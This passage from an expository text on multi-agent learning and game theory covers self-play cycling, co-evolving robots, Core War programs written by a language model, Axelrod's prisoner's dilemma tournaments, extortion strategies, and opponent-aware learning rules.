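Hide-and-seek agents kept finding new strategies, but a program can also end up where it started even though each version beats the one before. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors through self-play, and version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to play paper and beats version 1. Version 3 learns scissors and beats version 2, and version 4 beats version 3 by playing rock. A developer who compared each version only with the last would see constant improvement. But version 4 is identical to version 1, and if the cycle continues, so is version 301. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every version wins, draws and loses equally often on average.

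Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found a cycle like this in simulations of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast, but it could sense the predator only from 3 or 4 centimetres away. The predator won if it touched the prey within the equivalent of 50 seconds. Nolfi and Floreano evolved 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations, and tested each robot against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The top 20 on each side produced the next generation, with random mutations in their control networks.

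The predators alternated between chasing their prey and waiting for it to come close, while the prey alternated between keeping still near a wall and moving fast around the arena. Chasing works against prey that keeps still. Fast prey escapes a predator that chases but tends to run into one that waits. Still prey is safe from a waiting predator, but once most prey keeps still, chasing works again. In one run, the prey took up fast movement at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

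Nolfi and Floreano tested whether the robots were improving overall by having the best robot of each generation play the best opponents from all 100 generations. Later robots did no better than earlier ones, averaged over ten runs. The robots had found good strategies but kept losing them, because a strategy that beat the current opponent could replace one that beat many others.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that how often such cycles occur depends on how well the players play. They picture a game as an upright spinning top, with the strongest strategies at the tip of the handle and the weakest at the bottom. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre, but few ways to play extremely well or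 to lose to everyone.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be enormously wide. Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. The proof uses players who spend the opening placing stones on their own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Each player then looks up in a table which of the two should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle this long. No serious player would behave like this, so the proof shows that huge cycles exist but doesn't show how often a learner will get caught in them.

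For better evidence, the researchers took about 1,000 players of varying strength for most of the games they studied, mainly by changing how far ahead a search program looked, and recorded who beat whom. All the games they tested that people really play, including Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, had roughly the predicted shape, but some games that theorists invented did not. One exception was Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and the number of strategies a player has to mix grows as play gets better. The spinning top may therefore describe the games people choose to play, which are enjoyable partly because players improve with practice, so it is risky to assume that rivalries in business or war have the same shape.

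### Opponents who are too strong, and opponents who settle

A race can also stall when one side pulls so far ahead that the other gets no useful feedback. Nolfi and Floreano showed this in a more difficult arena with 13 obstacles, where the robots carried lamps and sensed each other's light. The researchers took the best prey from each of ten runs, stopped it from evolving further, and tried to evolve new predators against it from scratch. In eight of the ten cases, even the best of these predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. The early predators almost always scored zero, so selection could not favor the slightly better ones. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught it at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs, because they had started against prey as clumsy as themselves.

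The same loss of feedback could affect both sides of a two-sided race if one improved much faster than the other, because winning every time is no more informative than losing every time. If the hiders in the food game had always boxed in the seekers, neither team would have had much feedback to learn from.

In other cases the two sides remain evenly matched but stop improving. Suppose two programs have learned a cautious way of playing that always leads to a draw, worth half a point. One of them tries a new attack. With practice the attack would win 80% of games, but the first clumsy attempts win only 10% and lose the rest, so they earn an average of 0.1 points instead of 0.5. The program learns to avoid the attack and goes back to drawing. The same happens to its opponent, and both can keep drawing indefinitely although neither plays well.

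Ficici and Pollack (1998), in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, call such outcomes mediocre stable states. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) draws on their work and describes the designer's difficulty as keeping one side from collapsing without letting both settle into an equilibrium where they stop innovating. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe learning that fails through a kind of collusion, in which the parts of a learning system settle on a poor outcome that suits them all. This can happen without agreement or intention because each learner just avoids whatever has recently lowered its reward, as in the example of the two cautious programs.

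Unlike the equilibrium at 25 in the contest for a prize, where no amount of spending could have improved on the best reply, a mediocre stable state leaves a better reply available. The learner would have to get worse before finding it. These stalls are therefore partly a fault of the learning method, and a program that kept exploring while its results got worse might escape.

### Practising against the past

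The usual remedy for cycling is to keep an archive of past opponents and make each new version play against them. A slightly more complicated game shows why this can work. Suppose players are either novices or experts. An expert always beats a novice, and rock-paper-scissors decides games between players of equal skill. A program that faces only a novice playing rock can win by becoming an expert or by switching to paper. Switching is much easier, so self-play may cycle among novices forever. If the archive contains novices who play each of the three moves, only an expert can beat them all.

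Suppose the archive contains a novice that plays rock, one that plays paper and one that plays scissors. Whatever a new novice plays, it beats one of them, draws with one and loses to one, so it can come out ahead only by becoming an expert. If the archive lacked the scissors player, a novice could come out ahead by playing paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. The archive therefore has to cover the different styles at the program's current level.

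Czarnecki and colleagues prove a version of this for games in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy at the levels below. If each new version must beat every player in the archive, and the archive is at least as large as the largest level still to be crossed, training eventually reaches the top. In their experiments with sampled players, a new version only had to beat the archived players on average. Training with small archives went in cycles, and larger archives improved play but still left it cycling short of the best. Above a critical archive size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all the real games, though no archive was large enough in an invented game that consists entirely of cycles.

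Nolfi and Floreano also trained their robots against an archive of past opponents, a method called the Hall of Fame. Each robot faced ten opponents chosen at random from all earlier generations, instead of opponents from the last ten. This time both predators and prey improved steadily and changed strategy less abruptly. In direct matches, robots trained with the archive tended to do better than the original ones, though by less than their steady progress suggested.

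The archive did not always help. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera as well, both sides improved without an archive, because prey that could see a predator coming refined its escape instead of abandoning its strategy. Robots from these runs tended to beat robots that had trained with the archive. One likely reason is that an archive fills up with obsolete opponents, and practicing against them preserves old skills but leaves less time for new problems. After 100 generations, a robot that faces ten opponents drawn at random has only about a one in ten chance of meeting the latest one.

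Some races may have no overall winner. In most of their set-ups, Nolfi and Floreano could quickly evolve a specialist to beat a robot that did well against many opponents. They argue that when no strategy works against every opponent, cycling is not really a failure, because the best a population can do is switch quickly to whatever beats the current one. An individual that could switch within its own lifetime would do better still.

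More recent methods try to choose opponents instead of just storing them. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program from Google's AI company DeepMind, trained partly against "exploiters", agents that look for weaknesses in the main players. Benford and Lehre's *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* analyses mathematically why variety and difficulty both help. Some cooperation may help too. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* cites work by Moran and Pollack (2019) in which mixing cooperation and competition led to more complex behaviour. Even so, *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes cycling, forgetting and training collapse as frequent when opponents keep changing.

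### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined an archive with a language model that writes the competitors. The programs fight in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns running one instruction each. Instructions and data occupy the same memory, so a program can overwrite its rival's code. A program crashes if it tries to run a cell that contains only data, and the last program running wins. Some programs scatter data cells through the memory to crash their rivals, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before they attack.

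Each run starts with one program. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes new programs and revises existing ones over many steps. The best becomes that round's champion. In the next round, the model must write a program that does well in a battle against all the earlier champions, which never change. Within a round, the system sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive long enough to become the basis of a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

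For comparison, the researchers first trained programs against fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written programs, they ran a single round of 1,000 steps to produce a program that could beat it. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but on average each beat or tied with only 27.9%, because most had learned little beyond how to beat one opponent.

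Kumar and colleagues then ran the race 96 times, with many rounds in each run and a different human-written program at the start, and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. Later champions were more general, meaning they beat or tied with a larger share of these opponents. One of the strongest programs they report beat 80% of the 317. So the race produced an advantage over programs from outside it as well as over earlier champions, unlike the rock-paper-scissors program's endless run of wins.

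Part of the improvement may have come from extra revision rather than from changing opponents. Each round started from the earlier champions, so later programs had been revised more times than early ones. A fair test of whether changing opponents helped would give the language model the same number of revisions against a single fixed opponent.

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many earlier champions a new program had to face. Increasing the number from one to ten reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%. Yet generality rose even when each program faced only the previous champion. Programs can therefore cycle against one another while slowly improving against other opponents.

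Separate runs also converged to some extent. Kumar and colleagues compared champions by how well they did against each of the human-written opponents, and found that these profiles became more alike over the rounds, while the code stayed as varied as before. They compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals but do similar work. Many good programs started a large number of processes, which makes sense because a rival has to stop all of them.

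The convergence was weak and showed up only when many runs were pooled. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Champions within a run also changed less and less from round to round, partly because each round added one opponent to the archive, which matters less when the archive holds twenty than when it holds two. The growing archive doesn't explain why runs with different starting points became more alike, so that similarity is better evidence that Core War rewards a particular general way of playing.

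### Training the language model itself

The language model in *Digital Red Queen* wrote thousands of programs but learned nothing from them, since only the programs evolved. Other researchers use self-play to train a language model itself. The model plays a game in words against a copy of itself, and training makes the moves that led to a win more likely. The rules determine who won, so people don't have to write problems or mark answers.

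Several groups report that this kind of training improves reasoning as well as play. Kumar and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that self-play in an adversarial language game made a model better at reasoning, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who used adversarial games to develop a critic for language models' reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) also conclude that self-play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, encourages reasoning.

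This is more encouraging than the hide-and-seek tests, and the difference has a plausible explanation. The hide-and-seek agents had to learn everything from the game, including how to move, so what they learned was hard to separate from it. A language model already has ways of reasoning that it uses in many tasks. If a game rewards it for comparing options or checking a plan, the same habits could help it with a mathematics problem.

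Better reasoning after self-play doesn't prove that the rivalry caused the improvement, however, because any training that rewards careful thinking might have the same effect. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to compare self-play with the same amount of practice against a fixed opponent, and with the same amount of practice on ordinary reasoning problems. If self-play outperformed only the fixed-opponent training, that would support the idea that a changing rival improves reasoning more than an unchanging one, but practice on ordinary problems might still work better than self-play.

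## When repeated meetings make restraint pay

In the contest for a prize of 100, two agents who both held back did better than two who raced, but neither could safely hold back in a single meeting. If a new prize of 100 comes up every round, each agent can spend nothing as long as the other does the same, and race if the other cheats.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose both agents start by spending nothing, and each will race permanently once it catches the other spending. Restraint gives each of them 50 a round. An agent that unexpectedly spends a token amount wins the prize for certain and nets nearly 100 that round, but from then on each agent spends 25 and nets 25 a round. The threat to race is credible because neither agent can gain by stopping alone once the race has begun.

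Let w be the weight an agent puts on the next round. If w is 0.9, a payoff next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now, perhaps because the agent is impatient or because there is a 10% chance that the two never meet again. Restraint is worth 50 + 50w + 50w² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − w). It is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{50}{1-w}\ \ge\ 100+\frac{25w}{1-w}, \quad\text{or}\quad w\ge\frac{2}{3}.$$

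If the only reason to discount the future is that the meetings may end, a weight of 2/3 means the agents expect to meet three times in all, on average. But they must not know which meeting is the last. If they knew, restraint would unravel from the final round back to the first, as passing does in the centipede game.

The threshold also depends on how bad the race is, because a mild race is a weaker deterrent than a ruinous one. If racing left each agent with nothing, a weight of 1/2 would be enough. If it left each with 40, the weight would have to be at least 5/6.

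### When cheating stays hidden

Now suppose that extra cleverness stays hidden for L rounds. The cheat collects nearly 100 in each of them before the race begins, so restraint pays only if

$$100(1-w^{L})+25w^{L}\le 50, \quad\text{or}\quad w\ge\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/L}.$$

| Rounds before the other side notices | Smallest weight that sustains restraint | Expected number of meetings at that weight |
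|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 25.2 |

As a rule of thumb, restraint can hold only if the agents expect their dealings to last about two and a half times as long as cheating can stay hidden. Two agents with a weight of 0.9 can sustain restraint if cheating comes to light within three rounds, but not if it takes four. Faster detection can therefore sustain restraint just as greater patience can, and an agent may gain by letting its rival inspect it. Restraint in cleverness is especially hard to sustain because a better algorithm or a few more analysts are easier to hide than a new factory.

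Results alone are poor evidence of cheating. When both agents hold back, a coin toss decides who gets the prize, so an honest agent sometimes wins five times in a row. If each agent starts a race after losing five times in a row, a race will begin after 31 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) recommends breaking large moves into small ones, as in an arms treaty with many stages, so that each side risks little at a time and can respond sooner. Suppose the prize comes up once a year and the agents value next year's payoff at half of this year's, which is too little to sustain restraint. If they compete for 25 every quarter instead, the weight on the next round's payoff rises to 0.84, which is enough if each side can check the other every quarter. But if cheating still takes a year to discover, it stays hidden for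 four rounds and the required weight is 0.90, so the smaller steps don't help.

Axelrod gives the trenches of the First World War as an example of restraint between enemies. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and many settled into a system of live and let live. Units in mobile warfare met a different enemy each time, so they lacked this reason to hold their fire.

### Tit for tat against cleverer programs

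Racing permanently after one offence is only one possible response. To find out which responses do well, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one program defected, it earned 5 points and the other got nothing. The 14 entries and a program that chose at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore earn 600 points each per game, while two that always defected would earn 200 each.

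The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average score of 504. Anatol Rapoport submitted it, and it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Their average scores ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

Many of the entrants had tried to improve on tit for tat. One program, JOSS, copied it but defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated. Against tit for tat, JOSS first did this in round 6. Tit for tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated in turn, and the two began to alternate defections. Another unprovoked defection by JOSS in round 25 started a second chain of retaliation, after which both defected in every round. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated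 throughout.

DOWNING, a more sophisticated strategy, estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever would earn the most in the long run. It started with both estimates at 50%, which meant treating the other player as unresponsive to its choices, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many opponents punished it for this, and it came tenth.

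For the second tournament, Axelrod sent all entrants a detailed analysis of the first and made the length of games unpredictable. He received 62 entries from six countries, and tit for tat won again. Some entrants had concluded that they should be more forgiving. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Other entrants had set out to exploit forgiving players. TESTER defected in the first round to test its opponent, and if the opponent didn't retaliate, it went on to defect every other round. It did well against tit for two tats but finished 46th because too many opponents retaliated.

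Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As these disappeared, it declined, and it was extinct by generation 1,000.

One of Axelrod's four pieces of advice is "Don't be too clever". A program that assumes its opponent won't react to what it does can calculate perfectly and still provoke the defections it predicts. A very complicated program may also look random, which gives the other player no reason to cooperate with it. Tit for tat did well partly because other programs could easily learn that cooperating with it benefited them, whereas in chess it helps to keep an opponent guessing.

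The tournaments support a narrower conclusion than the slogan. DOWNING lost because it was programmed to start from the pessimistic assumption that other players were unresponsive. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin with the opposite assumption. In the second tournament, long programs did no worse on average than short ones.

### How much depended on the tournament

Tit for tat can't outscore an opponent, because it never defects more often than the other player has. It won by doing fairly well with nearly everyone. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit for tat would have come last if matches won had counted instead of points. They also split the programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments,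 against 30% for the most successful program. Total points are the right measure for an agent that wants as much as it can get, but matches won may be better where only relative position matters.

Luck also played a part in tit for tat's success. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the time. A more elaborate program of the same kind, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. It could break out of cycles of retaliation and stopped cooperating with opponents that seemed random.

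Tit for tat would also be too forgiving for the contest over a prize of 100. An agent could cheat for nearly 100, spend nothing in the next round while the other retaliates, and then return to sharing. Over the two rounds, this earns about as much as restraint, and most of it comes sooner. Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 if they both cooperate.

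### Mistakes and forgiveness

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program carried out the move it had chosen. If players sometimes defect by accident, two tit-for-tat players fall into the same echo as JOSS. After one mistake they take turns defecting, and the next mistake is as likely to produce constant defection as to restore cooperation. In a very long game with rare mistakes, they both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and take turns defecting in the rest. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose every move by tossing a coin.

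A more generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the echo. But a patient opponent who defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round only if the generous player retaliates. The generous player can therefore overlook at most one defection in three, or the opponent would gain points on average by defecting.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back, so cooperation resumes after two rounds. Against a player who always defects, though, win-stay, lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation, and the defector alternates between earning 5 and 1. That averages 3, as much as cooperators earn, and the 5 comes first, which favors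 defecting if earlier points count for more. If defecting against a cooperator earned only 4, the average would be 2.5, and sufficiently patient players would have no reason to defect.

*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that win-stay, lose-shift can repel a sizeable invasion by any other strategy when the payoffs are suitable, players are patient and mistakes are rare. It also notes that experiments with people had provided little support for win-stay, lose-shift.

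When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants might have planned for mistakes had they expected any. But tit for tat also fell behind in a more varied tournament of 272 strategies without mistakes. Most of the leaders there were products of machine learning, and Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. According to *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), most of these trained strategies used many rounds of memory. They cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players, which none of Axelrod's entrants had managed without losing more than they gained. Knight and colleagues therefore endorse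 revised advice that allows players to be clever and even a little envious.

### Why no strategy is safe

A strategy that does well in a tournament may not remain common once everyone has adopted it. With Axelrod's payoffs, and each round weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before, a player facing tit for tat earns 30 points in total by always cooperating, 26.3 by alternating between defecting and cooperating, and 14 by always defecting. No newcomer can do better than tit for tat in a population that plays it, so universal tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium.

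Evolutionary stability requires more, because a newcomer that does equally well can also spread. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, meets this requirement. The result applies when the future matters enough, which is also when reciprocity can work.

A strategy must specify what to do even in situations that never arise while everyone uses it. Among tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so an unconditional cooperator behaves exactly as they do and earns the same. Selection therefore favors neither, and unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 30 and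 defection spreads.

A more forgiving strategy can do better than tit for tat. Suppose an occasional newcomer defects in the first round and then plays tit for tat. It and tit for tat then take turns defecting endlessly, and tit for tat earns 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. If the newcomers resemble TESTER instead, tit for tat does better than tit for two tats. Which of these nearly identical strategies spreads depends on which newcomers appear, and no strategy is the best response to all of them.

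Reciprocity can also require more effort than unconditional cooperation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that a player using tit for tat spends energy interpreting the other player's last move. Unconditional cooperators then have an outright advantage, as they did in McNally and colleagues' evolving networks.

A population that always defects is no safer from invasion. A strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent behaves just like the others there, so it too can spread by chance. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can establish cooperation with it, and cooperation spreads again. In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen studied such indirect invasions, in which a harmless newcomer allows a second strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. In simulations they describe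 in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

Those simulations put no limit on how complicated a strategy could become. García and van Veelen conclude that greater intelligence won't stop the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise. Their argument concerns populations in which strategies appear by mutation and spread by success, but two firms that understand the danger of drifting into leniency could deliberately keep checking each other.

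### What can keep cooperation going

Mistakes can restore strict stability, although mixing several strategies cannot, since García and van Veelen's result also covers finite mixtures. If players sometimes defect by accident, unconditional cooperators and reciprocators no longer behave alike, and selection can favour one over the other. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for tat fails this test when players are patient, because an accidental defection sets off a cycle of retaliation that a player does better to end. Unconditional defection passes, so mistakes can also stabilise mutual defection.

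Axelrod concludes that cooperation can invade a population of defectors in clusters even when it can't do so one individual at a time. If defectors earn 10 points from one another, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 from each encounter and dies out. But it earns 30 from another tit-for-tat player, so a small group does better than the defectors if its members have 5% of their encounters with one another.

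The freedom to choose partners can either strengthen or weaken restraint. In the contest for 100, an agent might leave a partner who cheats. If the cheater immediately finds another trusting partner, it can net nearly 100 every round and has no reason to hold back. If it has to spend two rounds alone after each betrayal, its average falls to about 33, below the 50 it would get from restraint. Leaving therefore works as a punishment only when new partners are hard to find or can learn what the cheater did.

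A reputation makes that possible. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses strategies that respond to a stranger's record. Take the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection as 1, and let g be the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator and l the loss from being exploited. If

$$g<\frac{l}{1+l},$$

a share of up to l/(1 + l) of the population can cooperate, and this arrangement withstands small invasions by players who are more or less tolerant of bad records, including players who always defect. If l is 1, at most half the population cooperates. With Axelrod's payoffs, g is 1 and l is only 0.5, so the condition fails. Reputation of this kind works best where being exploited is very harmful and exploiting others brings little.

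### Reaching cooperation and keeping it

Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, a population may never find it, or may not stay there long. Nowak (2026) simulated both problems in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*. The simulated players remember one or two rounds, and either copy more successful players or switch to a random new strategy. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.95 and raises the other player's by 1, so mutual cooperation leaves each player only 0.05 per round better off than mutual defection.

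With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when between 0.5% and 5% of players mutated to a new strategy each generation. When fewer than 0.01% did, it spent more time defecting, because reciprocators that could invade a population of defectors appeared less often. Cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted into leniency. In large populations, frequent mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a varied mixture of strategies. Such mixtures can make cooperation last much longer, even though they are not strictly stable. In a population of 100, however, frequent mutation made cooperation end sooner.

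Nowak also found an equilibrium that populations could maintain but not reach. In some snowdrift games, a pair earns most when one player cooperates and the other defects, and two players do best by swapping roles every round. Players who remember only one round can sustain this arrangement if they start with it. From a random start, they tend to keep the same roles for long stretches and settle into a less profitable version of this habit, which players who swap every round can't invade. A little more cleverness does help here, because players who remember two rounds don't get stuck this way.

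These results depend on which strategies the players try. Nowak made new strategies likely to include responses that, like tit for tat's, were almost certain to be either cooperation or defection. When he drew the probabilities of cooperating evenly instead, few games reached the highest payoff.

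## Agents that influence how their rivals learn

An agent that learns from experience will cooperate more if cooperating raises its score. A rival can exploit this by playing so that whenever the learner's score improves, the rival's improves more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat also rewards cooperation, but it keeps the two scores equal. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can enforce an unequal split just as reliably.

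### How extortion works

Extortion makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping most of the gain. Let s_X and s_Y be the average scores per round of the extortioner and its rival over a long game, and let P be the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner chooses a factor k above 1 and enforces

$$s_X-P=k\,(s_Y-P).$$

With Axelrod's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), P is 1. In one of Press and Dyson's examples, k is 3 and the extortioner decides its next move by looking only at the last round:

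| What happened in the last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Its payoff above 1, minus three times the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the rival cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Each number in that column is 1/26 of the number beside it in the last column. Over a long game the changes must average out to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore also average zero, so the extortioner gains three times as much as its rival. This argument follows a short proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012), and it holds however the rival plays.

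If the rival always defects, both players end up averaging 1 point a round. If the rival cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the extortioner gets 2.56. If the rival always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the rival gets 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. That is the most the rival can get, so if it cares only about its own score, it should always cooperate. It still earns much less than the 3 points it would get from a fair partner.

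If the extortioner is too greedy, its rival has little reason to cooperate. With k at 5, the extortioner can score at most 3.94 and its rival 1.59, but as k grows, the rival's best score approaches 1. Press and Dyson simulated rivals that changed their strategy in small steps, always towards a higher score. With k at 5, all of them ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score, though Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

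A longer memory does not protect a player from extortion. Press and Dyson prove that when one player remembers only the last round, any result its rival gets with a longer memory could also be achieved by a strategy that remembers only one round. A theory of mind can help. A rival who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own score from 1.91 to 1 but the extortioner's from 3.73 to 1. The extortioner may then settle for a fairer split. But if it has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing only hurts both players. An extortioner therefore benefits from being unable, or seeming unable, to respond to threats.

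Laboratory results fit this reasoning. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People may have been less willing to punish a program because they couldn't expect punishment to put pressure on it.

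### Why extortion doesn't take over

Two extortioners do badly together. If each tries to gain three times as much as the other, both can succeed only if neither gains anything. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so once both have defected, they keep defecting and each earns 1 a round.

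In a population of unconditional cooperators, extortion is profitable only while it is rare. An extortioner earns 3.73 against a cooperator, more than the 3 another cooperator would earn, but only 1 against another extortioner, where a cooperator would earn 1.91. As in the snowdrift game, neither type can take over, and the population settles at four extortioners for every five cooperators, with both types averaging about 2.5. An unconditional defector would average 3.2 in this population, so the mixture doesn't last once defectors appear.

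Adami and Hintze tested a related coercive strategy that holds every rival's score at 2. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it averages 2.45 to its rival's 2, so it wins every match. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 from one another, and in the calculations they drove the coercive strategy to extinction from every starting mixture. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result. Coercive players could avoid extinction by cooperating with their own kind and coercing everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculate that such players would beat unconditional defectors if they made up more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be brief, however, because others could imitate the signal coercive players use to recognise one another, which would start another arms race over recognition.

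Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. Hilbe and colleagues found that win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners unless the population is very small. In a population of two, extortion does well because all that matters is outscoring the other player.

The strategies that resist replacement in large populations are often generous. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who enforce a fixed ratio between the two players' shortfalls from the mutual cooperation payoff, and who take the larger shortfall themselves. Two generous players average that full payoff, 3 points a round each. With a ratio of 1.5, if a rival averages 2.6, the generous player averages 2.4. The generous player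 never outscores its rival, but the rival can't raise its own average above 3 by defecting, because the generous player would then also average more than 3, and the two can't earn more than 6 a round between them.

Generosity has a limit, which depends on the size of the population, N. Stewart and Plotkin show that, when payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, no rival strategy has an advantage in replacing a generous one of this kind if the generous player's loss is at most

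$$\frac{2N-1}{N+1}$$

times the rival's. That is 1.97 in a population of 100 but only 1.25 in a population of three. In simulations with 100 players who could enforce such ratios, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When players could use any strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. These strategies are a tiny part of the possibilities, though, so this doesn't mean that populations were generous most of the time.

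Extortion can last when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and got more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage for the slower-evolving side the Red King effect. In most of the races described so far, the faster-adapting side had the advantage, but here adapting quickly made the symbionts exploitable.

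### Learning that anticipates the rival's learning

Press and Dyson's extortioner follows a fixed rule that a mathematician worked out in advance. A learning program would have to discover for itself that its behaviour affects what its rival learns. Most can't, because they are what researchers call naive learners, which treat other agents as a fixed part of their surroundings.

A program's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two learners, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total payoffs they expect. A naive learner works out which small change in θ₁ would most increase V₁ if θ₂ stayed the same, then makes that change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule known as LOLA, which maximises the payoff the learner would get after its rival's next update. Its own update is

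$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_1V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_2V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2.$$

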